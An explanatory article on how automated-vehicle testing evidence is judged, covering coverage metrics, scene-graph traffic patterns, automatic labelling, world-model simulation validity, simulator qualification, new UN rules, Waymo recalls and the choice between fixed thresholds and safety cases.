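The simplest coverage measure checks each attribute of the ODD separately. Suppose the ODD includes dry weather and rain, and high and low sun. In the parked-van scenario, the car travels at 7.6 m/s and the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead. Assume low sun dazzles the camera, which lengthens the delay before braking from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and rain reduces the braking rate from 7 to 4 m/s².

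| Conditions | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, high sun | 5.6 m | Stops |
| Dry, low sun | 7.9 m | Stops |
| Rain, high sun | 8.7 m | Stops |
| Rain, low sun | 11.0 m | Hits her at 2.9 m/s |

A tester who runs only the first three combinations covers dry weather, rain, high sun and low sun, so the score is four out of four, and the car passes every test. Pairwise testing would reveal the collision because it also requires the missing combination, rain with low sun.

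Testers can also measure coverage of parameter ranges. For example, they might divide the pedestrian's distance, from 2 to 12 metres, into five bins and count a bin as covered once it contains a run. In rain with low sun, the car stops for a pedestrian who appears 11.5 metres ahead but not for one at 10.5 metres, so a single run at 11.5 metres covers the bin from 10 to 12 metres without revealing the failure. Full coverage also doesn't show how the car handles values outside the ranges, such as the speed of a sprinting child.

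### Coverage of traffic patterns

Neither measure captures how the road users are arranged. Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each moment of traffic as a *scene graph*, in which the nodes are road users and the edges show who is following, beside or coming towards whom. They defined 18 typical patterns by hand, including a "cut-out" at a junction, where the vehicle in front leaves the lane. They then used software to search for these patterns in 17,000 scenes recorded in US cities and 2,050 scenes they had generated in CARLA.

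The cut-out at a junction appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% (about six) of the simulated ones. The simulation would still get full credit for this pattern under a score that only checks whether each pattern occurs at least once. Even when common patterns were present, some speeds were nearly absent. In one pattern, the simulated traffic included very few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres a second.

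Mühlenstädt and Bause also report that following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of recorded scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones. Overtaking isn't among the 18 patterns they list, so these figures are hard to check. The gaps reflect the script that generated the traffic, and don't show that CARLA can't produce such scenes.

A set of tests could contain all 18 patterns of road users and still miss dangerous weather or light, because the graphs don't include either. The dangerous run in rain with low sun could have the same graph as the harmless run in dry weather. The patterns also accounted for only 62% of the nodes in the two datasets, so they leave out much of what the road users were doing.

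Coverage scores also depend on correct labels. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to label recorded drives by 68 types of traffic conflict, such as one car turning across another's path. The small model learned from labels produced by a larger model that processes images and text. That larger model had learned from 8,000 scenes with mostly automatic labels. SCOUT labels a scene in about 7 seconds, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

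SCOUT's *F1 score*, which combines missed conflicts and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. About 21% of the labels SCOUT assigned for conflicts involving turning vehicles were wrong. If only a few scenes are labelled as containing a rare conflict, all of those labels could be wrong, and the tester would count the conflict as covered even though the car had never encountered it. SCOUT also uses the car's internal representation of the scene, so if the car misses a pedestrian, the label may omit the pedestrian too.

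### Does a generated scene count as evidence?

A world model may not generate the scene a tester asks for. *WM-Cov* therefore distinguishes *requested coverage*, the conditions the tester asked for, from *realised coverage*, the conditions the scenes actually contained. *Valid coverage* counts only conditions with plausible runs that aren't duplicates or artefacts.

Suppose a tester requests ten combinations of weather, light and road user. The generated scenes contain eight of them, but every run for two of those eight shows a pedestrian appearing from nowhere. Counting requests would give 100% coverage, but realised coverage is 80% and valid coverage is 60%.

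*WM-Cov* applies this accounting to 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator: 230 were valid failures of the driving system, 299 were plausible dangerous events without a confirmed failure, and 690 were artefacts. Selecting 100 events purely to maximise coverage yielded 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. *WM-Cov*'s selection method yielded 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with almost the same coverage.

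This comparison is less impressive than it looks because the method could use scores that already penalised artefacts. It shows why testers should check validity before measuring coverage, but not how reliably they can check it. The researchers themselves also audited the labels of 141 events. They agreed about the artefacts, but the exact labels matched in only 41% of cases, mainly because they disagreed about what counted as a duplicate.

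A separate experiment involved 360 requests to a simulator that used a world model, with two driving systems. All the requests produced some output, but only 304 produced complete runs. The simulator completed 174 of 180 five-second runs and 130 of 180 7.5-second runs. Counting requests instead of complete runs would therefore have overstated the number of 7.5-second tests by 38%.

*WM-Cov* also proposes a rule for when to stop testing. The tester stops when recent runs add little valid coverage and few new types of failure, and when the estimated failure rate is precise enough. Artefacts must also stay below a set limit, and no required condition may be missing. The tester chooses all the limits and how many recent runs to consider.

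A short series of runs without new failures is weak evidence that none remain. The paper acknowledges that its results don't show how much evidence is enough to establish safety.

### How testers qualify a simulator

Full coverage in a faulty simulator is still poor evidence, so someone has to assess the simulator too. ISO/PAS 34506:2026, reported in Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (November 2026), sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment. It covers the simulation's performance, how its developers built it, and how testers use it.

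A self-driving golf cart experiment from around 2020 shows why all three matter. Ryan, Fetcher and Imai report in *Using simulation* that the simulator could process only about 57 seconds of driving in each minute, and that the lag accumulated. At that rate, it would reach three tenths of a second after six seconds. In the first van example, that much extra delay turned a clean stop into a collision.

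The simulator's timing also varied between runs, so if a test gave a different result after engineers changed the cart's software, they couldn't assume that their change was the cause. Ryan and colleagues warn that off-the-shelf simulators may not have been developed to the quality traditionally expected of tools for safety-critical testing.

The simulated lidar was so slow that the testers used only the 30 degrees directly in front of the cart. They justified this by saying it made no difference to their test cases. The restricted simulator could be adequate for testing with a pedestrian standing straight ahead but not with a child running in from the side, so testers have to qualify a simulator for a particular use.

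Companies that test with world models may need to go beyond the new standard. Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the standard, hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods. According to Highways News, the standard can support the evidence for approval under UN Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

### What the new UN rules require

UN Regulation 185 sets conditions for approving types of automated vehicle, under an agreement in which countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) sets out common requirements to write into national rules, including those of countries such as the United States that don't use this approval system.

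The proposed GTR 26, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to carry out simulation, track and road tests, run a safety management system, and monitor their vehicles after release. They must also write a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The draft calls for regular independent audits, internal and external.

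Both sets of rules require virtual evidence to be credible, but it is only one part of a larger body of evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said at a meeting in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

Guidance will supply some of the detail. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a document for the UN vehicle forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026 that covers test environments, the structure of safety cases and how to provide evidence that a vehicle meets the requirements. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

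The forum adopted both texts in June 2026, voting on Regulation 185 on 24 June. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027, not about a month after the vote, as UN News reported. GTR 26 has no single starting date for manufacturers because each country has to put it into its own rules.

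### Recalls for flooded roads and closed lanes

Cars that pass their tests can still show faults on the road. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese article about world models and roadworks, reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 driverless taxis in May 2026 because some couldn't avoid flooded parts of the road, and 3,871 in late June because some might enter closed construction zones on fast roads and continue at high speed. The article is a secondary source, and Waymo's recall filings with NHTSA would be more authoritative for both figures.

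Waymo had already reported billions of miles of virtual testing. If DoNews is right, that much simulation can still leave faults in how a car handles ordinary hazards such as flooding and roadworks.

The simulations may have included floods and closed lanes and still missed the failures that led to the recalls. Suppose a car wrongly enters one in every 1,000 closed construction zones it meets. A tester who simulates 300 such zones, accurately and in realistic proportions, has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. If 3,871 cars then each meet one closed zone a week, about four of them will drive into one each week on average.

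The simulated scenes may also have been too easy. A camera might recognise clean, evenly spaced cones but miss dirty ones that the wind has moved. Or the car may have handled closed lanes correctly until a later software change introduced the fault.

Failures that look the same can have different causes. DoNews explains that a car might fail to recognise a closure, or might wrongly give priority to avoiding another risk. Testers could look for the recognition fault by varying the signs and cones, but they would need to add another hazard, such as a lorry moving towards the car beside the closure, to expose the fault in priorities.

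The size of a recall doesn't show how often the failure occurs either. Cars with the same software can share a fault, so a company may recall thousands of them after only a few incidents.

### What developers can do when the evidence falls short

More runs can cover conditions nobody has simulated, such as rain with low sun, but they won't help much if the simulator renders sunlight on a wet road badly.

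In that case, the tester needs another environment, such as a track with sprinklers and a dummy pedestrian late in the afternoon. Track tests are slower, so testers should save them for borderline cases. A new environment can also introduce new faults. When Ryan and colleagues put the golf cart on rollers in a small room, they had to scale down the distances. The cart's vision sensors then gave widely varying distance measurements, although they had been fairly accurate over the distances assumed in the cart's specification.

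Developers can also narrow the ODD by forbidding the car to drive in rain when the sun is low, provided the car has a tested way to leave traffic safely if a shower starts during a journey.

Monitoring after release can reveal problems that every test missed, but it is a poor substitute for tests that developers could have run beforehand, because the failures may injure people. It can also be slow. If 100 cars each pass a pedestrian in rain with low sun twice a day, and a car hits the pedestrian in one of every 100,000 such encounters, the first collision will take 500 days on average. Developers can learn sooner by recording warning signs such as late detections and sudden braking. Monitoring is most defensible when other evidence already suggests that the remaining risk is small.

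When monitoring finds a failure, developers should turn it into a set of new scenarios rather than a single replay. DoNews describes World Engine, a research system that finds dangerous moments in driving logs, reconstructs them and generates variations on the traffic. For a closed construction zone, the variations could change car speeds, cone positions and the behaviour of nearby drivers.

Developers also need to rerun their older tests after each repair. DoNews reports that researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan found a "seesaw effect", in which training made a driving model safer in some scenarios but less safe in others. Keeping some of the new variations out of training also helps, because a car that passes only the scenes it trained on may not have learned to handle the hazard in general.

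### Fixed thresholds or a structured argument?

One way to decide whether the evidence is sufficient is to set a fixed threshold, such as a failure rate below 1% in every required condition. Everyone knows the threshold in advance, so a company eager to launch can't decide afterwards that 2% is good enough. Outsiders can check the result, and competing companies have to meet the same standard.

A result that meets the threshold can still be misleading. Suppose the car completes 299 simulated runs in rain with low sun without a failure, which supports an upper limit of 1% on its simulated failure rate. If the simulator reproduces only 40% of real failures, as in the earlier example with 100 scenarios, the real rate could be as high as 2.5%. A company can also improve its coverage score by defining conditions more broadly. If it counts "any weather" as one condition, the score will no longer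 show that rain with low sun has not been tested.

A safety case can deal with these problems because the company making it must state and support its assumptions. The company might claim that its car avoids pedestrians in rain with low sun at speeds up to 17 mph. Its evidence could include simulated runs, track tests that check the simulator's detection and braking, and tests showing that the car keeps to that speed limit. Experts can question each part of the argument, such as whether water from the track's sprinklers affects the camera the way real rain does. Another company whose car never drives in rain can make a different argument, whereas a fixed list of tests may suit only one of the two cars.

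Critics of this approach can reasonably object that a well-written argument may persuade people of something false. The developer selects the evidence, and an auditor may lack the time or knowledge to notice what is missing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) describes a UN workshop held in May on wider use of virtual testing in vehicle rules. Participants still had to agree on several points, including safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need.

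Developers can combine the two approaches by using fixed thresholds within a safety case. Before seeing the results, they can specify the acceptable failure rate, the combinations of conditions to test, and how closely the simulator must match the track. Independent experts can then judge questions that the thresholds don't cover, such as whether the list of conditions leaves out a serious hazard. If the car misses a threshold, the developers should have to improve the car, restrict its ODD or gather better evidence, rather than simply write a more persuasive argument.
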